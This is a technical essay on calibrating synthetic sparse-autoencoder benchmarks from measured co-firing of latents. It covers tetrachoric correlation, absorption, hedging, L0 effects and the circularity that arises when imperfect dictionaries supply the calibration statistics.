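φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. The integral runs over the values of B's variable at which B fires, and the Φ term is the chance that A also fires at each value. The integral has no closed form, but a computer can try values of r until the integral equals 0.0015.

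| Correlation of the normal variables | Joint firings of A and B per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 880 |
| 0.86 | 1,500 |

The answer is about 0.86, although the phi coefficient for the same counts is only 0.33.

Statisticians call this the tetrachoric correlation. *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate* (Ekström, 2011) traces it to Karl Pearson in 1900. In one of Pearson's examples, a table of 2,081 smallpox patients, vaccination and recovery have a phi of 0.3 and a tetrachoric correlation of 0.6. Udny Yule objected that a hidden normal variable makes no sense for death, which has no degrees. Ekström proves that, when the two rates are fixed, each value of phi corresponds to exactly one tetrachoric correlation. A benchmark designer can therefore use the normal variables for convenience without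 believing that the language model contains them.

Neuroscientists use the same idea in reverse, to generate data. In the dichotomized Gaussian model, each neuron receives a normally distributed input and fires if the input is positive. Macke, Opper and Bethge (2010), in *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, give equations for finding the inputs' means and correlations from target firing rates and covariances, and state that the solution is unique whenever the targets are achievable. *Generating spike trains with specified correlation coefficients* uses the method to generate artificial neural recordings and extends it to correlations over time. This extension could help a generator keep a topic going from one sample to the next.

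SynthSAEBench's Gaussian copula is the dichotomized Gaussian in different notation. An Ising model could also match the pair counts, but the review *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* (2018) suggests the dichotomized Gaussian when the only aim is to generate data. The two models have about the same number of parameters but require very different amounts of computation.

### What 25 random factors can produce

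Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw the correlations in SynthSAEBench at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At a correlation of 0.05, A and B would fire together about 30 times per million tokens instead of 1,500. A correlation of 0.86 is 17 standard deviations from zero. The model also limits how correlated typical features can be, because the 25 shared variables account for only about a quarter of a typical feature's variance (25 × 0.1²). Even two features with identical weights would have a correlation of about 0.25.

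Ordinary pairs are closer to the measurements. At the average firing rate in Levinson's dictionaries, the random correlations would give a mean absolute phi of about 0.0012, roughly half the value Levinson measured. But Levinson's strongest pairs, with a phi of about 0.13, correspond to a correlation of about 0.6 between the normal variables.

Choosing the weights deliberately wouldn't fix this if there were thousands of tight clusters. For the features in a cluster to have correlations of 0.86 with each other, the shared variables must supply about 86% of their variance, and their 25 weights must be nearly the same. Each cluster then amounts to a direction in a 25-dimensional space, where at most 25 directions can be perpendicular to each other. Random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 in size, so features in unrelated clusters would typically have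 correlations of around 0.17, positive or negative. Two unrelated features with the firing rates of A and B should fire together 20 times per million, but they would do so about 70 times at +0.17 and four times at −0.17. Among 2,000 unrelated clusters, features in the two closest would have a correlation of about 0.7.

In one ablation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of shared variables from 1 to 100, with the correlation scale at 0.075, and found almost no effect on the SAEs. They explain that this number changes the pattern of correlations but not their strength. In fact, the standard deviation of the correlations rises tenfold over that range, but only from about 0.006 to 0.056, so the ablation didn't test correlations as strong as those in pairs like A and B.

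A few shared variables are better suited to modeling topics than tight pairs of rare words. Prieto and colleagues note that a small number of principal components often approximates the covariance of real text well. But rare words contribute little to that covariance, so a good approximation can still miss every such pair.

One remedy is to give each cluster its own shared variable, with weights only on the cluster's few members. This would add little computation. A full correlation matrix would also work, but drawing a sample from it would take several hundred times as many multiplications. The standard SynthSAEBench model uses neither, so its strong co-firing has to come from the hierarchy.

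### A correlation or a parent?

The hierarchy can't reproduce A and B exactly either. If A is B's parent, B never fires alone.

| Setting | A and B together | B without A |
|---|---|---|
| Measured counts | 1,500 | 500 |
| Correlation of 0.86 | 1,500 | 500 |
| A as B's parent | 2,000 | 0 |
| Typical positive correlation in SynthSAEBench | 30 | 1,970 |

The choice affects the SAEs being tested. If B never fires without A, absorption adds little to an SAE's reconstruction error, but if B fires without A 500 times, absorption causes an error on a quarter of B's firings.

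A parent-child link makes sense when nearly all of the child's firings fall on the parent's tokens, the parent is fairly rare, and the link remains in a regression that controls for other latents. Zhang and colleagues accepted a containment of 70%, which A and B would meet. A stricter cut-off, such as 95%, would fit the generator's rule better, though nobody has tested which works best. Pairs that don't qualify could get a correlation or a softer link instead. For A and B, the softer link would make B fire on 15% of A's tokens and 0.05% of the others. This would match all four cells of their table, but the designer would have to add this kind of link to the generator.

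Mutually exclusive siblings are a stronger reason to use a hierarchy. Suppose a latent B′ has the same counts as B, including 1,500 joint firings with A, but never fires with B. B and B′ then each need a correlation of 0.86 with A. Two variables that correlate this strongly with a third must also correlate with each other, here by at least nearly 0.5. B and B′ would therefore fire together more than 100 times per million tokens, although the measured count is zero and only four would be expected by chance.

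Each of the three pairs has a solution on its own, but no valid correlation matrix contains all three. In neuroscience, *The Ising decoder* (2010) reports the same problem: the chosen correlations generally don't form a valid matrix. It replaces them with the closest valid matrix, so the simulated neurons have correlations that differ somewhat from the targets.

The repair would badly distort the correlations among A, B and B′. If the starting estimate for B and B′ is −0.17, the closest valid matrix has correlations of about 0.69 between A and each sibling and −0.05 between the siblings. A and B would then fire together about 850 times per million instead of 1,500. It is better to assign parents and exclusive siblings first and fit correlations only to what remains.

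Sampling noise can also make the estimated correlations contradict each other, because a generator with 16,384 features has about 134 million of them to estimate separately. Fitting the weights on the shared variables directly to the reliable counts avoids this, because any set of weights gives a valid correlation matrix as long as the shared variables account for no more than 100% of each feature's variance.

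### Pairs too rare to measure

Suppose two latents each fire once per 100,000 tokens. In two million tokens, about the size of the GPT-2 sample that Clarke and colleagues used, each fires about 20 times, and we would expect 0.0002 joint firings by chance. The joint count will usually be zero even if the latents are related. If they shared 15% of their firings, the count would still be zero about one time in 20. A count of zero therefore rules out only correlations above about 0.8, while a single joint firing would raise the estimate to about 0.7.

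Standard software can report false correlations for such pairs. R Documentation's *tetrachoric* describes a widely used statistical function that replaces zero counts with 0.5 by default. For B and B′, where chance predicts four joint firings in a million tokens, this gives the reasonable estimate of −0.17 used above. For the two rare latents, 0.5 is 2,500 times the count expected by chance, and the estimate becomes about +0.6. Almost all pairs of rare latents have a joint count of zero, so a generator fitted this way would give nearly all its rare features strong positive correlations with each other.

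Brown and Benedetti (1977), in *On the Mean and Variance of the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient*, found significant bias when the smallest of the four cells in the table is below 5. Two unrelated latents with equal rates must each fire on about one token in 630 to reach five expected joint firings in two million tokens. At most 22% of the latents in Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionary fire that often, so fewer than one pair in 20 consists of two such latents. A rarer latent can still reach five expected joint firings if its partner is common enough. Two unrelated latents that each fire once per 100,000 tokens would need 50 billion tokens to reach five.

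Widening the window to blocks of 256 tokens helps a little, raising the expected count for the two rare latents from 0.0002 to 0.05. Pooling latents into groups helps more. Two groups of 100 such latents form 10,000 pairs, with two joint firings expected by chance in total, so a count of 20 would be clear evidence that the groups are related. That would be enough to assign both groups to a topic, though not to identify which pairs are related. For individual rare pairs, the designer has to rely on an assumption, such as independence within a topic, and should try more than one.

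### Checking the fit

A designer can fit the settings on half of the text and compare the generator's output with the other half. This exposes sampling noise but not errors in the model's form, since many models can match the same rates and pair counts.

Macke and colleagues compared a dichotomized Gaussian with an Ising model that had the same firing rates and pair correlations. In populations of 100 neurons that each fire 10% of the time, the two models gave clearly different distributions for the number of neurons active at once. With strong enough correlations, the Ising model's distribution had two peaks. In large populations, the dichotomized Gaussian was much more likely than the Ising model to have every neuron silent.

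For an SAE, the equivalent quantity is the number of latents active on a token, whose average is L0. The variance of this number follows from the firing rates and pair counts, so it mainly tests whether the fit has reproduced them. The test is sensitive because small errors add up across pairs. Suppose every pair of features in a generator with an L0 of 34 fires together 5% more often than it should. No single pair would look wrong, but if the features were meant to be independent, the variance would rise from about 34 to about 92.

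A designer could use the distribution of the number of active latents per token to check structure that pairwise measurements don't determine. They could compare the share of tokens with fewer than half the average number of active latents, or more than twice the average, in the measured and synthetic data. The measurements can't come from a TopK dictionary, which fixes the number of active latents per token.

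Comparing cluster sizes is another check. With plug-in calibration, the search that Clarke and colleagues used can run directly on the generator's firings. If the pair counts agree but the real clusters are larger, the generator is probably missing links among groups of three or more. Counts over blocks of tokens would show whether topics last long enough.

### Which statistics matter most

No generator will match every statistic, so it helps to know which ones affect whether an SAE can find the features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified SAE training method recovers all the true features if the data meets certain conditions. One condition is that, for any two features, the fraction of one's firings that coincide with the other's (the containment) must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

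Chen and colleagues also tested the threshold on synthetic data with 256 features, three of them active in each sample. The threshold was 1/16, or about 0.06, and the share of features recovered fell sharply as the largest containment approached it.

With 16,384 features, the threshold is 0.0078. A fires on 75% of the tokens where B fires, so the containment of B in A is 0.75, almost 100 times the threshold. A would break the condition even without B, because it fires on 1% of all tokens and therefore on about 1% of the tokens where any unrelated latent fires. In SynthSAEBench, every child fires only when its parent does, so its containment in the parent is 1.

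SAEs still find many of SynthSAEBench's features, so the condition isn't necessary for learning them. The theorem also assumes that the number of active features stays bounded as n grows, and it covers a training method in which each latent has a fixed negative bias and learns independently of the others. The threshold is therefore a poor test of whether a TopK or JumpReLU SAE can learn the features, and is more useful as a hint about what makes them hard to separate.

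A second condition is that features fire at roughly similar rates. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, half the features fired less often than the rest. A method with one target firing rate for all latents recovered far fewer features once the rare ones fired less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. A version with several groups of latents, each with its own target rate, still recovered a fair share of the rare features when they fired less than a tenth as often. In real dictionaries, the most common latents fire millions of times as often as the least common.

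Activation strength also matters because, under the theorem, finding a feature that is weak whenever it fires takes exponentially more latents. Counts of yes-or-no firings don't measure strength.

The theorem suggests first matching the spread of firing rates and each latent's strongest overlap with any other. To measure that overlap, a designer could find each latent's highest containment in another latent, excluding latents that fire very often, then set the number and tightness of parent-child links to reproduce the distribution of these values. Matching the typical correlation between pairs deserves less effort, because it mattered little in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's ablations. A generator with no pairs like A and B could match a real dictionary's median phi almost exactly and still make the benchmark too easy.

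## What an imperfect dictionary does to the measurements, and the circularity that follows

The calibration of A and B treated the latents' counts as the features' counts. Suppose instead that the language model has a general feature A, active on 10,500 tokens per million, including all 2,000 on which B is active, and that A's latent stays silent on 500 of B's tokens. The latents then produce the same counts as before, so the counts can't distinguish this case from one in which B really does occur without A on a quarter of its tokens.

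Several faults of SAEs produce errors of this kind, and they don't all push the counts in the same direction.

### Absorption hides the parent

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traced such missing firings to the pressure for sparsity. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE could represent it with two active latents, one for the word and one for the letter. But it can get the same reconstruction with only one active latent by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and not firing the S latent on that word.

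They demonstrated this with four perpendicular features, one active on 25% of samples and three on 5% each. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one rare feature could fire only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever that rare feature was active. The table shows how this changes the pair's co-firing statistics.

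| | True features | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's firing rate | 25% | 20% |
| Share of the child's firings with the parent | 1 | 0 |
| Lift | 4 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.40 | −0.11 |

A perfect hierarchy has turned into two latents that never fire together.

The same thing happens in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b. One latent fires on most words that start with S, but on "short" a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Once Chanin and colleagues removed that component, silencing the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

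They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Their rates are probably too low, because they counted a case only when the letter's own latents didn't fire at all and one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest.

Absorption distorts the measurements more than ordinary missed firings do, because it removes the parent's firings on tokens where the child also fires. If A's latent missed 500 of its 10,500 tokens at random, only about 95 of those would be B's tokens, and the lift would stay at its true value, also 95. When absorption places all 500 misses on B's tokens, the lift falls to 75 and the containment falls from 1 to 0.75, which makes a language model look less hierarchical than it is.

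A high L0 causes the opposite error. Chanin and colleagues found that in low-L0 SAEs, latents for a word's first letter seldom fire on words that start with other letters, but miss many that start with their own. In high-L0 SAEs, these latents miss few words but fire on many that start with other letters. The extra firings raise a latent's apparent containment of all other latents, even unrelated ones.

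### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption requires one latent for the parent and another for the child. If the dictionary is too narrow to have both, the latent it has can reduce the reconstruction error by pointing partly towards the missing feature. *Feature Hedging* demonstrates this with one latent and two features, P and Q. When Q could fire only with P, and did so on a fifth of P's firings, the latent pointed mostly along P but had a component along Q about a quarter as large. When Q was less likely to fire if P fired, the component along Q was negative.

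In a strict hierarchy, this mixing distorts the latent's direction but not the counts, because P is active whenever Q is. If Q can also occur without P, the counts can change too. In another version of the test, P fired on 25% of samples, and Q fired on 20% of those and 10% of the rest. A latent that also responded to Q alone would fire on 32.5% of samples instead of 25%, and anything that accompanies Q would seem to accompany P. A negative component lowers the latent's score when P and Q are both active, so weak joint firings may disappear. Hedging would thus tend to exaggerate both positive and negative associations, whereas absorption weakens or reverses the link between parent and child.

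Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging on language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. An old latent that had mixed in a feature should lose that component once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, then subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. In one case, a new latent tracked CSS scripts in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of that direction tracked the "rel" attribute, which web pages often use to link such scripts.

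Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at every width up to 65,536. The measure concerns directions, so it doesn't show how many co-firings are wrong. Choosing a narrow dictionary isn't a simple way to avoid absorption, because it increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs also absorb less but hedge more, because their inner levels are in effect narrow SAEs.

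### An L0 that is too low

Even a dictionary with room for every feature can mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it during training. The latents for the four features each gained a component of the feature correlated with all of them, with the same sign as the correlation.

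Training produces mixed latents because they reconstruct better. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error. Too high an L0 did less harm. At 18, many latents were still correct, while at 5 all of them were mixed.

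The net effect on co-firing is hard to predict. Mixed latents respond to one another's features, which should strengthen their correlations. But a low L0 also allows fewer joint firings, since 11 active latents form 55 pairs and 5 form only 10.

A generator calibrated to the SAE's firing rates also copies the L0 that somebody chose when training the SAE. Suppose a language model has 80 active features per token and the SAE has an L0 of 41. The generator will have 41 active features, and the benchmark will reward SAEs for a level of sparsity that is wrong for the language model.

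As a check, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose computing the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. In their toy models, this average is lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b, the L0 this method selects coincides with the best sparse-probing results, and they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. However, the check relies on correct latents being nearly perpendicular. If features that fire together have similar directions, as Li and colleagues' results suggest, the average could be lowest at an L0 other than the true one.

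### Latents that must make room

The fixed number of active latents in a TopK SAE lowers the average pair count by only a few percent, but the distortion on individual tokens can be much larger. Suppose a token has 70 active features and the SAE activates 50 latents. If it dropped 20 features at random, 51% of the pairs would remain, but it keeps the highest-scoring latents, so weak features lose the most pairs. On a token with 30 active features, the same SAE still activates 50 latents, and at least 20 of them are surplus. If some topics activate more features than others, a TopK dictionary will undercount pairs in those topics and add spurious pairs elsewhere.

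Giving each latent a fixed threshold, as Levinson did for BatchTopK, stops latents from competing to fire during measurement. But the SAE learned its directions under that competition, so fixed thresholds remove only part of the bias.

### An adjective removes the noun's latents

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" ought to leave the latents for "shovel" active. In August 2026, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They built 200 sequences from sentences such as "This is a shovel", adding up to five adjectives, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. The first adjective usually had the largest effect, and in deep layers it alone deactivated around half.

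The tests covered SAEs for five sizes of Gemma 3, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Bolik and colleagues note that TopK SAEs, like those for GPT-2, can't keep all the old latents while adding new ones. The Gemma SAEs don't have this limit, but they also lost latents, in much the same pattern as the other SAEs. Their training includes a Matryoshka loss, which should reduce absorption, so absorption is unlikely to be the main cause.

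Interference might also explain why latents disappear, since an adjective's directions overlap slightly with those of the noun's latents. To imitate it, Bolik and colleagues added random latent directions to the noun's activation. This removed a similar share of latents in some layers of the Gemma models, but it didn't reproduce the rise with depth. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the latents that had been active in an earlier layer before disappearing had scores near zero on the noun, so the new activation strongly opposed few of them.

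It isn't clear how much of the loss is an error. Adding an adjective also moves the noun to a later position and changes its context, which may change the model's own features. In that case the counts would be accurate, and it would be wrong to expect a noun to keep its features.

If the losses are errors, they affect the pairs that a co-firing study is meant to measure. Suppose a noun has an adjective in 30% of its occurrences, and the noun's latent fails to fire on half of those. The measured lift between the noun's latent and the adjective's latent would then be about 41% too low.

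### Different seeds, different pairs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

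Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in a smaller model. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other SAEs.

Pairs are less stable than single latents, because both members have to reappear. If latents reappeared independently, about 56% of pairs would recur when 75% of single latents do, and 9% would when 30% of single latents do.

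The average covers two main groups of GPT-2 latents, a larger one that reappears in nearly every run and a smaller one that reappears in almost none, with relatively few latents in between. The unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones, so two unstable latents would fire together by chance about a sixth as often as two stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that silencing unstable latents affected reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than silencing stable ones, even when they silenced four times as many unstable latents to make up for the difference in firing rates.

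A designer could therefore restrict the counts to stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the most reproducible latents of many runs. After brief tuning, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. Nobody seems to have counted co-firing in such a dictionary. Choosing stable latents also doesn't prevent absorption, which can recur in every run.

Leaving out the unstable latents may also discard real structure. As a group they span a similar subspace in every run, so they may be different descriptions of the same structure. Counting firings for the whole group would avoid choosing between descriptions, but the group's effective dimension is 59% to 65% of the activation space, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, which is far too large to treat as one topic.

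### A null dictionary

SAEs can also score well when much of the dictionary is random. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of restricted SAE on Gemma-2-2b and Llama 3 8B:

- a frozen decoder, with latent directions fixed at random values
- a soft-frozen decoder, with each direction kept within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start
- a frozen encoder, in which training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder

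The best of these came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But across layers, models and variants, with three seeds each, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure co-firing, but a frozen encoder would be a good control for it. Unlike shuffling, it keeps the text, the language model and the sparsity rule, and removes only what the SAE learned about when its latents should fire. If a co-firing statistic is the same in the fully trained SAE and the one with a frozen encoder, it isn't evidence of learned features.

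Random latents would still fire together unevenly, because activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the latents' scores were roughly normal, the correlation between two random encoder directions would typically be about 1/√m, where m is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. If m were 400, the typical correlation would be 0.05, the same as in SynthSAEBench's standard model, and the strongest among the 2.7 billion pairs in one of the Gemma dictionaries would be about 0.3. A pair like A and B, at 0.86, would stand out from this background, but the weak correlations that make up most of a measured distribution might not.

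Li and colleagues found that latents that fire in the same documents tend to have similar directions. Training with a decoder frozen at random directions could test this link, because the decoder couldn't learn to arrange its directions by topic. If the link survived, it would have to come from encoder directions that follow their decoder directions.

### The loop, with numbers

Plug-in calibration treats all these errors as properties of the language model. In the example where A is active whenever B is, A's latent misses 500 of B's 2,000 tokens, so the measured containment is 0.75 and the designer sets the generator to that value. If an SAE trained on the synthetic data also misses a quarter of the joint firings, its latents will fire together on 1,125 of B's 2,000 tokens, a containment of 0.56.

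| | True containment | Joint firings that A's latent misses | Containment among latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1.00 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Generator, same fault | 0.75 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Generator, no fault | 0.75 | 0% | 0.75 |

The designer would at least see from the gap between 0.75 and 0.56 that something was wrong. The last row is more worrying because the synthetic data exactly matches the containment measured on the language model, although the true values differ.

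That outcome is quite plausible for an SAE with an L1 penalty. If B never fires without A, any L1 penalty, however small, favours absorption. In the generator, though, B fires without A on 500 of its 2,000 tokens, and absorption causes an error on those 500. If both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, full absorption lowers the total loss over B's tokens only when the penalty is above about 0.24. The toy experiment in *A is for Absorption* used a penalty of 0.00003.

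A benchmark calibrated this way could therefore contain very little absorption, because absorption in the original dictionary had weakened the hierarchy that causes it. SAE designs that prevent absorption would gain nothing on such a benchmark.

### Does the benchmark favour its own source?

The circularity would distort the benchmark's settings even if only one SAE design existed. When the benchmark is used to compare designs, it may also favour the design whose dictionary supplied its statistics.

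A generator that exactly matched the firing rates and pair counts measured from a TopK SAE would have the same number of active features in every sample. A TopK SAE with the right k would suit this data perfectly. A JumpReLU SAE would get no benefit from its ability to use more latents on tokens with many active features.

Either problem can occur without the other. If every design missed the same quarter of joint firings, the benchmark would be inaccurate but wouldn't favour any design. If two designs had opposite errors, an average of their statistics might be about right, but a generator based on just one of them could still favour that design.

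One could test whether a benchmark is biased towards the SAE design it was built from by building a generator from each of four designs and training all four on data from each generator. The benchmark is biased if SAEs do better on data from their own design than their results on the other data would predict. Nobody seems to have done this. SynthSAEBench's rankings mostly stayed the same when individual settings changed, but those changes didn't come from different dictionaries. The test would also need several training recipes for each design, since Matryoshka SAEs came first in one study on SynthSAEBench and last in another.

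### Several dictionaries instead of one

The simplest precaution is to repeat the measurement with different widths, designs, L0s and seeds, and to give the generator a range instead of a single value. Researchers have done parts of this separately. Clarke and colleagues varied the width, Levinson compared training runs, and Zhang and colleagues varied L0.

A range of measurements can still exclude the true value. Zhang and colleagues measured a containment below 1 for first-letter latents at every L0, although every word in the narrower groups starts with the letter. Averaging the measurements would make this problem worse, because it reduces the random differences between seeds but not an error that all the dictionaries share.

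It would help to choose dictionaries whose errors should have opposite signs. Containment measured with a standard SAE at low L0 tends to be too low because of absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has less absorption, and its general latents may fire on some children that occur without the parent, which would make measured containment too high. The true value is more likely to lie between the measurements from these two dictionaries than between those from two standard SAEs, though nobody seems to have checked this for co-firing.

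### Measuring where the answer is known

On synthetic data, a researcher can run the whole co-firing study twice, once on the true features and once on the latents of a trained SAE, and see how the results differ. The precision and recall that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute on SynthSAEBench determine the error in a latent's firing rate:

latent's rate = feature's rate × recall / precision

Pairs need a separate comparison. If two latents each catch 88% of their features' firings and miss the rest independently, both will fire on 77% of the occasions when both features fire. A much lower percentage for parent and child features would be a sign of absorption.

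The standard set-up has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so at most a quarter of the features can have their own latent, and at most one pair in 16 can have a separate latent for each feature. The remaining pairs would show how hedging affects the counts.

The toy experiments on absorption, hedging and L0 are small versions of this remedy. Bolik and colleagues tried something close to it by training SAEs on up to 5,000 known features. They compared the latents that fired when two features were both active to those that fired for each feature alone. Sufficiently wide SAEs kept most of the expected latents. With 50 dimensions and up to 100 features, the overlap scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1. But each feature fired independently on 20% of samples, so a model with 5,000 features had about 1,000 active at once, far more than the L0 of any SAE in common use. They report similar results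 at other levels of sparsity.

No one seems to have published the errors for a full set of pair counts. Even if someone did, a correction based on them would apply only to data like the generator's, because the amount of absorption depends on how strict the hierarchy is.

### Simulate and refit

A designer can avoid correcting the counts by comparing latents only with latents. This takes five steps:

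1. Measure co-firing in an SAE trained on the language model.
2. Choose settings for the generator and draw synthetic activations.
3. Train an SAE of the same design, width and L0 on them.
4. Measure co-firing in that SAE in the same way.
5. Change the settings and repeat until the two sets of measurements agree.

Economists use the same method, called indirect inference, for models that are easy to simulate but hard to fit directly. They fit a simpler model (the SAE's role here) to both the real and the simulated data, and adjust the simulation until the two fits match. The simpler model can be wrong, as long as it is wrong in the same way on both datasets.

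In the example of A and B, an SAE trained on data from a generator with a containment of 1 would give a measured containment of 0.75 if its latent missed the same quarter of firings. The designer would then keep the correct setting of 1, which plug-in calibration would have rejected.

The amount of compute is manageable at the size of SynthSAEBench. Trying every combination of three values for each of five settings takes 243 training runs, or about 60 to 80 hours on one H100. Matching a dictionary of 16,000 latents or more would take longer, and so would repeating each run with several seeds.

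A harder problem is that different settings can produce the same latent statistics. A true containment of 1 with absorption and a true containment of 0.75 without it both give a measured containment of 0.75, so the search could stop at either. Similarly, adding more rare features that the SAE fails to learn may leave the latents almost unchanged.

Matching the similarity between the decoder directions of A's and B's latents, as well as their co-firing, would help to tell some of these cases apart. Under absorption, B's latent has to contain part of A's direction, as the "short" latent contained part of the S direction. If B really occurs without A, its latent doesn't have to. Matching both statistics wouldn't settle the question if the language model's own features for A and B have similar directions.

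A statistic held out of the fit, such as the effect of adjectives, is also a useful check. In real text, adding an adjective removes 20% to 60% of the latents. If adding a compatible feature to a synthetic sample removes few, the generator is missing something, even if its pair counts match well.

Nobody seems to have done this kind of fit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare SAE behaviour on synthetic and real data informally. They note, for example, that a higher L0 lowers latents' precision and raises their recall in both, but they don't adjust the settings to match the size of any such effect.

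### Labels and words instead of latents

The circularity disappears if the co-occurrence figures don't come from an SAE. Spelling provides exact labels for some features, because "short" starts with S wherever it appears. A tagged corpus gives the joint frequencies of parts of speech, and documents labeled by topic show how long topics last.

These figures describe the text, and a language model may not represent every labelled property on every token. Linear probes come closer to measuring what the model represents, because they detect a labelled property in its activations. Chanin and colleagues trained one for each letter and found that no Gemma Scope SAE had letter latents as accurate as the probes. Counting how often pairs of probes fire together would give co-firing rates free of absorption. However, a probe for one property can respond to another that usually accompanies it, and probes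 can be trained only for properties that someone has labelled.

The toy autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, which learn from word co-occurrence, go furthest in this direction. Words aren't features either, and no single word represents a feature for legal language or for position in a sentence. Still, if word pairs and latent pairs showed a similar spread of containment after matching for frequency, a fault in the SAE would be a less likely explanation for the spread.
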